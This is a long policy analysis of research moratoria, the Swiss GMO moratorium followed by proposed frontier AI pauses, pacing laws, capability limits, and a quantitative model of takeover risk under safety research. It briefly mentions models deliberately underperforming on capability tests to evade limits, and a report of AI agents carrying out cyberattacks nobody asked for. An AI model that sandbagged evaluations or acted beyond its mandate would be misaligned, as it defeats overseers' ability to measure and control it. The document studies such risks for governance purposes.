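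Five years was too short for the research. The projects began only in the second half of 2007, vandals damaged a field trial near Zurich in June 2008, and a legal complaint delayed another trial until 2009. NFP 59's *Nutzen und Risiken der Freisetzung gentechnisch veränderter Pflanzen* (2012) reports that protecting the trials cost a further 3 million francs, a quarter of the programme's original budget. The last projects finished at the end of 2011, a year after the moratorium was due to expire.

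The first extension, to November 2013, is easy to justify as a wait for information. The programme had money, staff and a planned end date, and the government wanted time afterwards to turn the results into law. But the government had not said which results would lead it to let the moratorium lapse. When it consulted the cantons and other interested groups, it found that the pattern of opinions had hardly changed. Every cantonal government supported the extension, but some wanted it to be the last.

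NRP 59 presented its results in August 2012. Its projects found no harm to beneficial organisms, soil life or soil fertility, and it concluded that genetically modified crops posed no special risks to the environment or to health. Modified and conventional crops could grow side by side, but Hofmann (2012) reported in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that Switzerland still lacked the legal rules and modified crops suited to its conditions. The crops then available would bring farmers almost no benefit, according to TagesWoche's *GM plants represent low risk say scientists*.

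Opponents called the report biased. The campaigners quoted in Informationsdienst Gentechnik's *Swiss GMO study based on industry data* (2012) pointed out that none of the projects had studied long-term effects on health. The programme had relied on a review of foreign research instead. But the moratorium applied only to growing modified crops. Switzerland had approved four modified soya and maize products as food or feed, though shops chose not to sell them. An unanswered question about eating modified crops is therefore a weak reason to extend a moratorium on growing them.

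The industry association scienceindustries (2012) argued that science could hardly justify another extension, and that the country should discuss whether marketing interests were sufficient reason for one. Parliament extended the moratorium in 2013 and has extended it three times since.

| Decision | New end date | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | November 2013 | Wait for the results of NRP 59 and put them into law |
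| March 2013 | November 2017 | Public opposition; freedom from genetic engineering as a mark of quality |
| June 2017 | December 2021 | The same |
| March 2022 | December 2025 | Too little data on gene editing; no political consensus |
| June 2025 | December 2030 | A law on new breeding methods is not ready |

The reasons given in 2013 and 2017 were the same as in 2005. The initiative had rested mainly on public opposition and the marketing of Swiss food, neither of which NRP 59 could have resolved by finding the crops safe. These may still be good reasons. A country is entitled to decide that it does not want a technology, and if farmers had little to gain from the crops, the country lost little by doing without them. But these are arguments for a ban, and Parliament has in effect maintained one by renewing the moratorium every few years.

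Coexistence is more complicated, because it was both an old objection and a solvable practical problem. Swiss law requires that modified crops leave both conventional production and consumers' freedom of choice intact. To ensure this, officials have to set distances between fields to limit cross-pollination, keep the harvests apart and decide who keeps the records. They drafted an ordinance on this in October 2005, before the vote, and intended to revise it once NRP 59 reported. Farmers' organisations said in 2009 that the moratorium must stay until there was a workable solution.

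After the programme concluded that coexistence was possible, the government proposed more detailed rules and special zones for modified crops. Parliament clearly rejected them in 2017. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2021), Parliament also deleted the government's legal mandate to write coexistence rules during the moratorium. Because Parliament had cancelled this work but kept the moratorium, legislators could no longer reasonably say that the moratorium was waiting for those rules. The European stop on approvals, by contrast, ended once the awaited legislation was in force.

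Consumer choice is harder to classify. Hirter and Linder found that 84 percent of those who voted for the moratorium also agreed that consumers should be free to choose between modified and unmodified products, even though they had just voted to keep Swiss-grown modified products off the market. Perhaps, as the survey suggests, they meant a choice that consumers make together at the ballot box. If they meant a choice between labelled products in a shop, reliable labelling and separate supply chains would have satisfied them, and both again depended on the rules that Parliament rejected.

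Gene editing raised a new question. Scientists first showed in 2012, seven years after the vote, that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place. Older methods insert foreign genes, which a laboratory can identify almost with certainty. A small edit may look exactly like a natural mutation, so inspectors often cannot tell an edited plant from an ordinary one, and labels become hard to enforce. The government argued in 2021 that it had too little data to judge the risks of such plants, and that stakeholders wanted to see what the European Union would do. Most respondents to its consultation supported another extension. The federal expert committee on biosafety opposed it, and several research organisations took no position, saying the decision did not rest on scientific criteria.

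Parliament's next step does not fit the argument from new uncertainty very well. When it extended the moratorium in 2022, it told the government to draft an approval procedure for plants from new breeding methods by mid-2024 (economiesuisse's *Parlament beschliesst Ausnahme für neue Verfahren im Gentech-Moratorium* (2022) welcomed this as an important step). The government published a draft in March 2025. The edited plants, which officials said they knew too little about, now have a possible way out of the moratorium, while no comparable route is planned for the older kind of modified crop, which Switzerland spent five years and 15 million francs studying. If missing knowledge were the main obstacle, one would expect the older crops to have the way out instead.

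The latest extension is mostly due to legislative timing. The National Council, the lower house, approved it by 153 votes to 42 in March 2025 because the moratorium would otherwise have expired before the new law was ready, Swissinfo reported. The upper house approved it in June with no votes against, according to Wild beim Wild's *Extension of the Moratorium on Genetic Engineering* (2025). In June 2026, Schuller reported in *Gentech* that the European Parliament had backed looser rules under which some of the new plants count as conventional, and that both sides in Switzerland were calling for action. Switzerland depends heavily on seed bred in the EU, so it may soon have to deal with varieties that count as conventional there but as genetically modified in Switzerland, with no affordable test to distinguish them from ordinary plants.

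Each moratorium would have lapsed if Parliament had done nothing, so the default favoured approval. This made little difference because large majorities were willing to vote for an extension. An end date requires a legislature to decide again, but the legislature need not base that decision on the research.

### Three chosen cases

Both pauses that ended had an exit condition that people could meet through their own work. Biologists could design containment, and officials could write a review policy, without first discovering how dangerous the research was. This suggests that a pause is more likely to end if it waits for a safeguard or procedure that somebody is assigned to produce. It also suggests that funding research, one of the seven checks, is not enough. NRP 59 was a serious programme with a clear conclusion, and Parliament extended the moratorium the following year without disputing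 that conclusion, because it had never made its decision depend on what the research found.

These three pauses are not enough to estimate how often pauses end because of a finding about the danger. They are well known, lasted long enough to leave records, and produced arguments that people still have. Pauses that ended quietly when a study came back clean, or that everyone forgot, are much less likely to be chosen as examples. Even if three pauses were picked at random, and 63 percent of all pauses ended because of a finding about the danger, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of the three did.

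The counting is also arbitrary. Switzerland could count as one failure, or as one reasonable extension followed by four weaker ones. The recombinant DNA pause was a failure if the test is whether the hazard was known when it ended, but a success if the test is whether research resumed safely. A meaningful success rate would require listing every moratorium declared in some field and period, with its stated exit condition, and defining success before looking at how each one ended.

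Even a complete list would not show what would have happened without the pauses. Biologists might have adopted the same containment in 1975 without stopping first, or an accident in those seven months might have led to much harsher laws. Swiss farmers might have planted almost no genetically modified crops anyway. The harm and benefit of a pause both depend on what would have happened without it, and for these three there is no otherwise identical case to compare them with.

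## What are the proposed AI pauses waiting for?

The biologists of 1974 were waiting for containment and American officials in 2014 for a policy, and both groups could produce these themselves. Since 2023 people have proposed many pauses, bans and slower schedules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. Each proposal has to specify what stops, what its supporters are waiting for, who would produce it, and how the stop ends.

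### Six months in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on every AI laboratory to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the week before. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system that followed them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

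People can write such protocols without first discovering anything. But nobody had the job of bringing the laboratories together, and the letter came with no budget. Six months was a minimum, so the pause would not end automatically after that time. The signatories also wrote that powerful systems should be developed only once people were confident that the effects would be positive. Using that as the exit condition would have required a forecast about jobs, politics and war, which no safety protocol could supply.

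No leading laboratory joined the pause. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, founded an AI company, xAI, the same year. That April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore have unintentionally kept to the letter's terms for part of the six months, but no shared protocols resulted.

Developers did write safety rules later, without pausing training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy in September 2023 that required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks. Each company wrote its own rules and largely judged its own compliance, which is much less than the signatories of the pause letter wanted.

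Like Koh and Sanguanmoo, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the 2023 call was premature. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or carry out cyberattacks. Amodei compares studying their alignment (whether they reliably do what their developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

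Amodei's company was building a competitor to GPT-4 at the time, so he has an interest in this verdict. It also applies to only part of what the signatories wanted. The proposed pause probably did come too early to yield knowledge about dangerous AI. But lawyers and engineers did not need a more powerful model to work out what access an auditor should get. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access only in September 2026, three and a half years after the letter. That work did not strictly require a pause, though a deadline might have got it started.

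### Prohibitions, with and without a way back

The same institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can develop such AI safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Current products could stay on the market.

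The organisers of the 2015 gene-editing summit also set both a technical condition and a public one. A pollster could measure public support for superintelligence within weeks if somebody specified the question, the countries and the majority required. Scientific consensus is harder to get. Researchers can't observe a superintelligent system until one exists, so they would have to reach agreement based on theory and experiments with weaker systems. Many of the people who know the weaker systems best work for companies that want to proceed.

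The statement doesn't define whose agreement would count. One supporter might accept a vote by nine in ten AI researchers, and another might not accept any vote. Both can sign, but only the first is asking for a moratorium.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill combines a ban with a pause, as the bioethics council's 2002 cloning proposal did.

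Unlike the ban, which would last unless a later Congress repealed it, the pause on advanced development needs an exit condition. Finished licensing rules would be an achievable one, because officials in a new department could write them without first finding out whether superintelligence is safe. But systems with the listed precursor traits would still be illegal. If that list covers today's AI, as the magazine's headline suggests, the ban would still prohibit most of what the pause had stopped, so ending the pause would change little.

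### Asking for a brake

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let countries "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to pause. In automated AI development, AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems.

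In terms of option value, the employees want governments to acquire an option they don't yet have. Keeping open the choice to stop is valuable only if governments can stop. Two countries that can't check each other's data centres may be unable to agree to a slowdown that both would prefer. Developing the tools for such checks would cost far less than a pause, and people who disagree about the danger could support it. That work would not settle when anyone should use the tools.

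The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good response. It found empirical support for the first, but the case for the other two rests more on qualitative argument. IFP could not rule them out, and it thinks the risks are serious enough to justify preparation. It also calls the word "pacing" vague.

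IFP's own version is conditional. Analysts would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as selling more access to existing models, building applications, or doing research that makes further automation safer. The company would not have to stop anything else, and AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Automated research could continue once the safety problems were solved.

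IFP is much more specific than the 2023 signatories about who should do the preparation. It recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (a US government body) and a consortium that would build, among other things, a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify. It prefers measures that would cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research turns out to be harmless. Until somebody finds the thresholds, nobody can tell how close any company is to one.

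### Plan A, and a pause as a stopgap

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A* shortly before the employees' letter. It is a recommendation in the form of a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two governments first declare how much computing power they have and pause all new training runs. After long negotiations, training resumes under rules that make AI research public, so each side can see and object to what the other is doing. They also agree to build new data centres where the rival could easily seize them, which gives each side a reason to destroy its own machines if the deal collapses.

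The plan therefore has two exit conditions. The pause on training ends once there is a working agreement, and the slowdown that follows ends once there is confidence that the systems are aligned. Diplomats and engineers could produce the agreement, but no one can promise when that confidence will come. In the story it comes in 2040, but the plan does not set that year as a deadline.

The scenario also includes Plan S, a much longer stop, which one of its writers said "might even be better than Plan A". A reader who favours a long stop proposed using the time to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could make the decision. This proposal does specify what the pause would wait for, but the writer thought that raising the whole world's intelligence enough to matter was almost impossible in less than 30 years, and still very unlikely in 60, even under a global ban on AI development.

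About a week after the employees' letter, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for rules that the United States could adopt alone.

The simplest proposal is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. Companies would keep earning money but could not train anything new. This leaves gaps, since they might stockpile training data beforehand, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

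Another option replaces the full stop with minimum shares of computing power. A company might have to devote 70 percent to serving customers and 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors would find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research, so the rule would require companies to publish nearly everything they do with the safety share. A company that used it to improve its models would pay the full cost, but its competitors would benefit too.

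Alternatively, companies could use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least about nine months earlier. The last option, which the team considers ideal but hard to carry out, is to limit risk directly. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company causes a catastrophe in the coming period, and the government would set the maximum chance allowed.

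The team's example caps each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, defined as an irreversible AI takeover, at about 1 percent a month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 42 percent, since 1 − 0.99⁵⁴ is about 0.42. The team calls the cap "enormously high", but its example assumes that the risk at full speed would be 75 percent. Someone who thinks the risk at full speed is 5 percent would find the same cap pointless.

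The full pause is a stopgap that ends when the government has one of the gentler rules ready. That is a good exit condition because officials and auditors can meet it through their own work, and AI Futures Project recommends that they start pilots immediately. But the proposal sets no deadline for them to finish. The second American pause on gain-of-function research was also supposed to last only until officials had written a new policy, and they missed their deadline.

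By December the team wanted to start sooner, and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. American officials would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If they failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

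Lifland is unusual in stating what should happen if the hoped-for development does not occur. The proposal waits for information about the Chinese government's intentions, which no laboratory could supply. Somebody would have to judge when negotiations had failed, and that is difficult because negotiators can nearly always hope for one more round.

### Amodei's waiting period

In June 2026 Anthropic said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped (The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026)). Scientific American reported that the company gave few specifics beyond citing treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block models that fail safety tests. He reserved stronger measures for a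 time when AI might be more like nuclear material than aeroplanes.

By September Amodei thought that developers had to slow down, because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed three steps. Companies would accept embedded evaluators, democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and those countries would then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He said explicitly that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

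In November, Amodei (2026) added numbers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law with five elements, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Meanwhile, Anthropic would observe a 14-day wait as an experiment.

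This pause ends on a set date rather than when a particular finding is made. On day 91 the company may proceed unless the agency has acted, so the default favours developers. Research continues in the meantime because the company can keep using its older models.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calculates how much time Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waits would add. If humanity is six model generations away from losing control, six waits add up to 84 days. On the same assumption, the 60- to 90-day waits in Amodei's proposed law would add 12 to 18 months. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. His proposed law would reach the lower end of that range only if progress stopped completely during each wait, and the voluntary waits would fall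 far short of it even then.

The company has also paused some of its own work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that it postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January. It wants to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve alignment. Anthropic has also held back general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. In both cases it is waiting for safeguards that its own staff are building, and more than 100 additional people are moving to such work. These conditions are promising by the standard of the earlier cases. But Anthropic is also the judge of whether they are met, and Constantin reports that it will extend the January date if it "is not satisfied with its progress".

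Amodei's view of a general pause is less settled. In the November essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. On 6 December he wrote that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He rated the chances of that as "very low", adding "but we should try" (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026). The pause would also have to be verifiable (Betz, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 2026).

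The two statements are compatible if his main objection to pausing is that rivals would continue, since a verified global pause would remove that objection. But he describes only a condition for starting the pause, not how it would end. Anyone can safely support a pause that will almost certainly never begin, so what Anthropic does to make such an agreement possible is more useful evidence of his position.

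### Limits that rise

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's November essay. Laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grows and as people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that limits are needed because even a perfectly aligned AI vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

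This is close to Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive cap, but with the laboratories acting in place of the regulator. The limit stays where it is unless the safeguards are proven, which is the right default for a step that nobody can undo.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested measuring the limit by perplexity, a score for how well a language model predicts the next fragment of text before later rounds of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures perplexity on private computer code that it keeps out of training. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity and falls as models improve, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. At about 0.76, models began solving open mathematical problems. Under Pachocki's proposal, laboratories would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour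 had reached a concrete milestone.

Engineers can work towards a monitoring milestone, and it measures protection separately from danger. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI has already paused once, stopping the training and evaluation of its top models in September at a "real competitive cost".

| Proposal | What stops | What it waits for | Who would produce it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
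| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models beyond GPT-4 | Shared, audited safety protocols | Laboratories and outside experts | Not before six months; no default |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody in particular | When both exist |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence and its "precursors", plus a pause on advanced development | Nothing, in the case of the ban | Nobody, in the case of the ban | A later Congress could repeal the ban |
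| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Tools for slowing down | The US government and other countries | No pause to end |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | All new training runs | A verifiable agreement | The US and Chinese governments | Training resumes under joint rules |
| AI Futures Project's US stopgap | Improvement of frontier models | A gentler rule that auditors can enforce | US officials and auditors | The gentler rule replaces it |
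| IFP's thresholds | Automated research that crosses a danger threshold | Safer methods and better defences | Companies and public agencies | Research continues once it is safe enough |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones | The passing of time | Nobody needs to | After 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it |
| Amodei's global pause | Frontier development in every country | Agreement with China before it can start | Governments | On terms they would have to negotiate |
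| Anthropic's delay | Training of its next models | Better security and alignment | Anthropic's staff | In January, if Anthropic is satisfied |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Progress past an agreed level | Proof that safeguards work | The laboratories | The limit rises |

### Starting now or at a signal

The 2023 letter and Lifland's proposal call for immediate pauses. IFP's thresholds and OpenAI's limits take effect only when a model or a research programme reaches a measured level. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed an early version of this idea. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model failed, its developer would pause and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would resume after analysing the danger and meeting set safety thresholds.

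A trigger imposes little burden if the danger never comes. It also lets people who disagree about the future agree on a policy, since those who think a threshold is decades away lose nothing by accepting it. IFP makes this point about disputes over how fast AI research can speed up.

But a trigger is useful only if people notice in time that it has been met. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the point it calls Automated Coder, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Outsiders can't observe that preference, and a company might not want to admit it. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees that AI has passed this point, it may have passed more dangerous ones. IFP cites evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, if officials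 took three months to certify that a model had crossed a threshold, newer models would by then be able to complete tasks about a third longer.

This helps explain why the team disagreed about when to begin. Its members' median estimates for the arrival of Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030. In the summer, some thought aggressive pacing should clearly start immediately, while others expected an immediate start to be neutral or only slightly good.

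A pause that starts now avoids the problem of detection, but the losses it causes are certain and begin on the first day. It also needs an exit condition from the start. A triggered pause needs one too, and developers can't simply wait until the trigger no longer applies, because once they discover that a model can design a pathogen, further testing won't reverse that finding. They can resume only when they have a safeguard, or when somebody decides to accept more risk. Alaga and Schuett's scheme and OpenAI's limits both provide for the safeguard. Without a matching safeguard, a threshold would become a ban once a model crossed it.

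### Too weak, too vague or too convenient

Häggström's main complaint is that Amodei wants to slow down when he should stop. In an earlier post, Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first plan to slowing to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he revised the 50 to 85. He also rejects making the slowdown conditional on competitors doing the same. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should delay that outcome whatever its rivals do. One alternative he mentions is to abandon the project altogether, which would be a self-imposed ban.

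Lifland objects to the timescale. His team believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, more than the American lead over China allows, and it doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. These critics dispute how large the danger is and how long the remedy would take, so a longer waiting period would satisfy them only if it added years.

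Plan A has drawn the same criticism. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that somebody might discover a method for building superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that a plan to make research public would spread it. He wanted legal limits on what researchers may tell each other. The writer who replied was open to this but worried that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. Helping the public do that is one purpose of the plan's transparency.

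The measurement problem is most serious for OpenAI's limits. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to Pachocki on 4 December that each laboratory measures perplexity on its own private code, so nobody can compare the results. The score also misses whatever a model learns after the early stage of training. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss of about 0.904 in Kaplan's figures, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. If a limit covered only the early stage, laboratories would put more effort into reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring outputs. Kaplan thinks this may be more dangerous.

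His objection applies to only one measure, not to limits in general. The AI Futures Project suggests a broad index of capabilities that includes some private tests. Companies might deliberately train their models to do badly, but the team expects auditors to catch this, for example by training a model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether its score jumps. Estimates of risk are harder to defend. The AI Futures Project concedes that companies would put pressure on the assessors, and that a hostile government could use these subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. Counting 60 or 90 days is much easier, though somebody would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable.

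Other critics think the companies are proposing what suits them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slowdown. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) notes that a company with billions of dollars coming in would keep that revenue while its competitors stood still. Under the rule that companies must spend all their computing power on customers, for example, the company with the best model when the rule took effect would go on selling it, and a newcomer could not train a better one.

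The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Anthropic's June statement was not "a genuine call to slow down". The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" against China (The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026)). That accusation is also self-interested, but it matters because Amodei's proposed global pause can't start unless the Chinese government believes the offer.

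A proposal can benefit the person who makes it and still be right. Whether it would bind that person when it became inconvenient matters more, and the critics have a stronger case on that question. Karpf argues that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a model for embedded evaluators, have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. In October safety advocates said that a leaked Anthropic bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Altman and Brockman's essay names no outside body to verify the limits.

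Anthropic does lose something by delaying, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It could answer part of the criticism before January by publishing what its security and alignment teams must achieve before training starts, and by letting its embedded evaluators report whether the teams have achieved it.

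## Would an AI pause produce the knowledge it waits for?

In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding describes the main motive for a pause as the hope that safety research will catch up in the meantime, but doubts that any realistic pause would clearly do more good than harm.

Whether research catches up depends on how much each month of work reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. If each month removed 10 percent of the remaining danger, a one-year pause would remove about 72 percent of the original danger. At 1 percent a month, it would remove only about 11 percent. Two people who disagree only about this rate could therefore disagree about whether a one-year pause is worthwhile.

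In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan builds a model around this unknown number and asks whether a government could keep two promises at once. One is that the risk of catastrophe will never exceed a set level in any month. The other is that AI development will not fall so far behind schedule that a rival catches up.

### The danger of having a model and of building the next one

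Gan separates two kinds of danger. State hazard is the danger that a model already running will act against its developers' intentions, and it accumulates with each month the model runs. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability rises, not how fast.

A pause stops new development steps but leaves existing models running, so state hazard, the risk that accumulates while they run, continues. When work resumes, the company still has to take the same steps. If researchers have learned nothing during the pause and development then continues at its old speed, the pause has only added months of exposure to state hazard.

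Safety knowledge reduces both dangers. Let *F* be the capability of the best model, *h*(*F*) its state hazard per month, *k*(*F*) the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and *S* the stock of safety knowledge. The hazard at any moment is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × (speed at which *F* rises)] × exp(−*S*).

When this number is small, it is roughly the chance of a catastrophe in the next month, meaning that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the number. In the main version of the model, knowledge gained from today's systems protects people equally well from every later system, which is a generous assumption.

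### What goes into the model and what comes out

The model covers the period from the Automated Coder milestone, when AI fully automates software engineering, to the point when AI outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task.

Gan takes several of the inputs from judgments by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Regulation based on outside risk assessments would cut the risk to about 40 percent. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The AI Futures Project offered the two risk figures as an example and said it was highly uncertain about them.

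Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that a company normally uses half of it for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

The productivity of safety research then follows from the two risk judgments. Gan treats the regulated case as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that, for the risk to fall from 75 to 40 percent, a month of research at the usual level of spending must remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. This figure is only an implication of the AI Futures Project's guesses, not evidence about safety research.

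Under the model's assumptions, more computing power speeds up research, but with strongly diminishing returns. Twenty times the computing power makes research only 2.7 times as fast.

| What the company does with its computing power | Time to halve the danger from later models |
|---|---|
| Usual shares, with 5% for safety research | 8.0 months |
| Everything serves customers | 16.1 months |
| Capability research stops and its share goes to safety research | 3.7 months |
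| Everything goes to safety research | 2.9 months |

The model assumes that half of normal progress in safety research needs no dedicated computing power, since researchers can, for example, study the systems already in use. A pause that makes companies use all their computing power to serve customers, like the AI Futures Project's stopgap, therefore halves the speed of safety research in the model. Such a pause would give officials time to write rules but would be a poor way to learn about alignment.

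The risk ceiling is about 5 percent a month for the three companies combined. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model alone would be 57 times the ceiling. Getting below the ceiling requires halving that hazard about 5.8 times, which takes at least 17.2 months even if all computing power goes to safety research. Development can take at most 30 months, the 18 it takes at full speed plus the 12 before a rival catches up.

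If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the 17.2 months becomes more than 30. A government could not then keep both promises, even if it spent the whole period on safety research. It therefore cannot guarantee both unless it can rule out productivity that low.

This limit is close to the assumed value. If the AI Futures Project had expected regulation to cut the risk to only 60 percent, the same method would put the productivity of safety research at about 0.43 times Gan's value, and the guarantee would be impossible. The result is much less sensitive to the 75 percent full-speed risk. Gan also ran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent and got the same limits, because the ceiling falls in proportion to the full-speed risk.

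The ceiling also allows a high cumulative risk. If the risk stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of a catastrophe would be 77 percent. Such a rule provides real safety only if the risk stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

If research is less productive than expected, a fixed-length pause still ends on time but leaves more risk than people hoped, whereas a risk ceiling makes the delay longer. In the scenario, one way of enforcing the ceiling requires a year of delay at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter.

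### Learn, then replay

Gan constructs a plan, learn-then-replay, to find out what a government could guarantee. For up to a year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and builds no stronger AI. It then follows the capability path it would have taken at full speed, reaching every milestone exactly a year late.

Growing computing power makes the second phase much safer than the original path. After a year, the company has four times as much, so the capability research that would have taken half of its computing power at the start now takes an eighth. The company can use the other seven-eighths to produce safety knowledge until the period ends.

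With a full year of learning, this plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that productivity, it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. If research is as productive as assumed, the chance is 2 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, the model does not determine whether any plan would work.

This leaves customers with no AI services for 30 months. They lose everything they would have had in the first two years, and 13 percent of the value over five years. The five-year share is much smaller because most of the value comes late, when there is far more computing power and the models are better. These figures measure only what the services are worth to customers. How a company without customers would pay for its data centres for two and a half years is a separate and serious problem.

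In a version with smaller losses, 7.5 months of learning come first, and customers then get 39 percent of the computing power. Customers lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years and about half of the value over two years. But this version works only if research is at least as productive as assumed, and even then an 8 percent risk remains.

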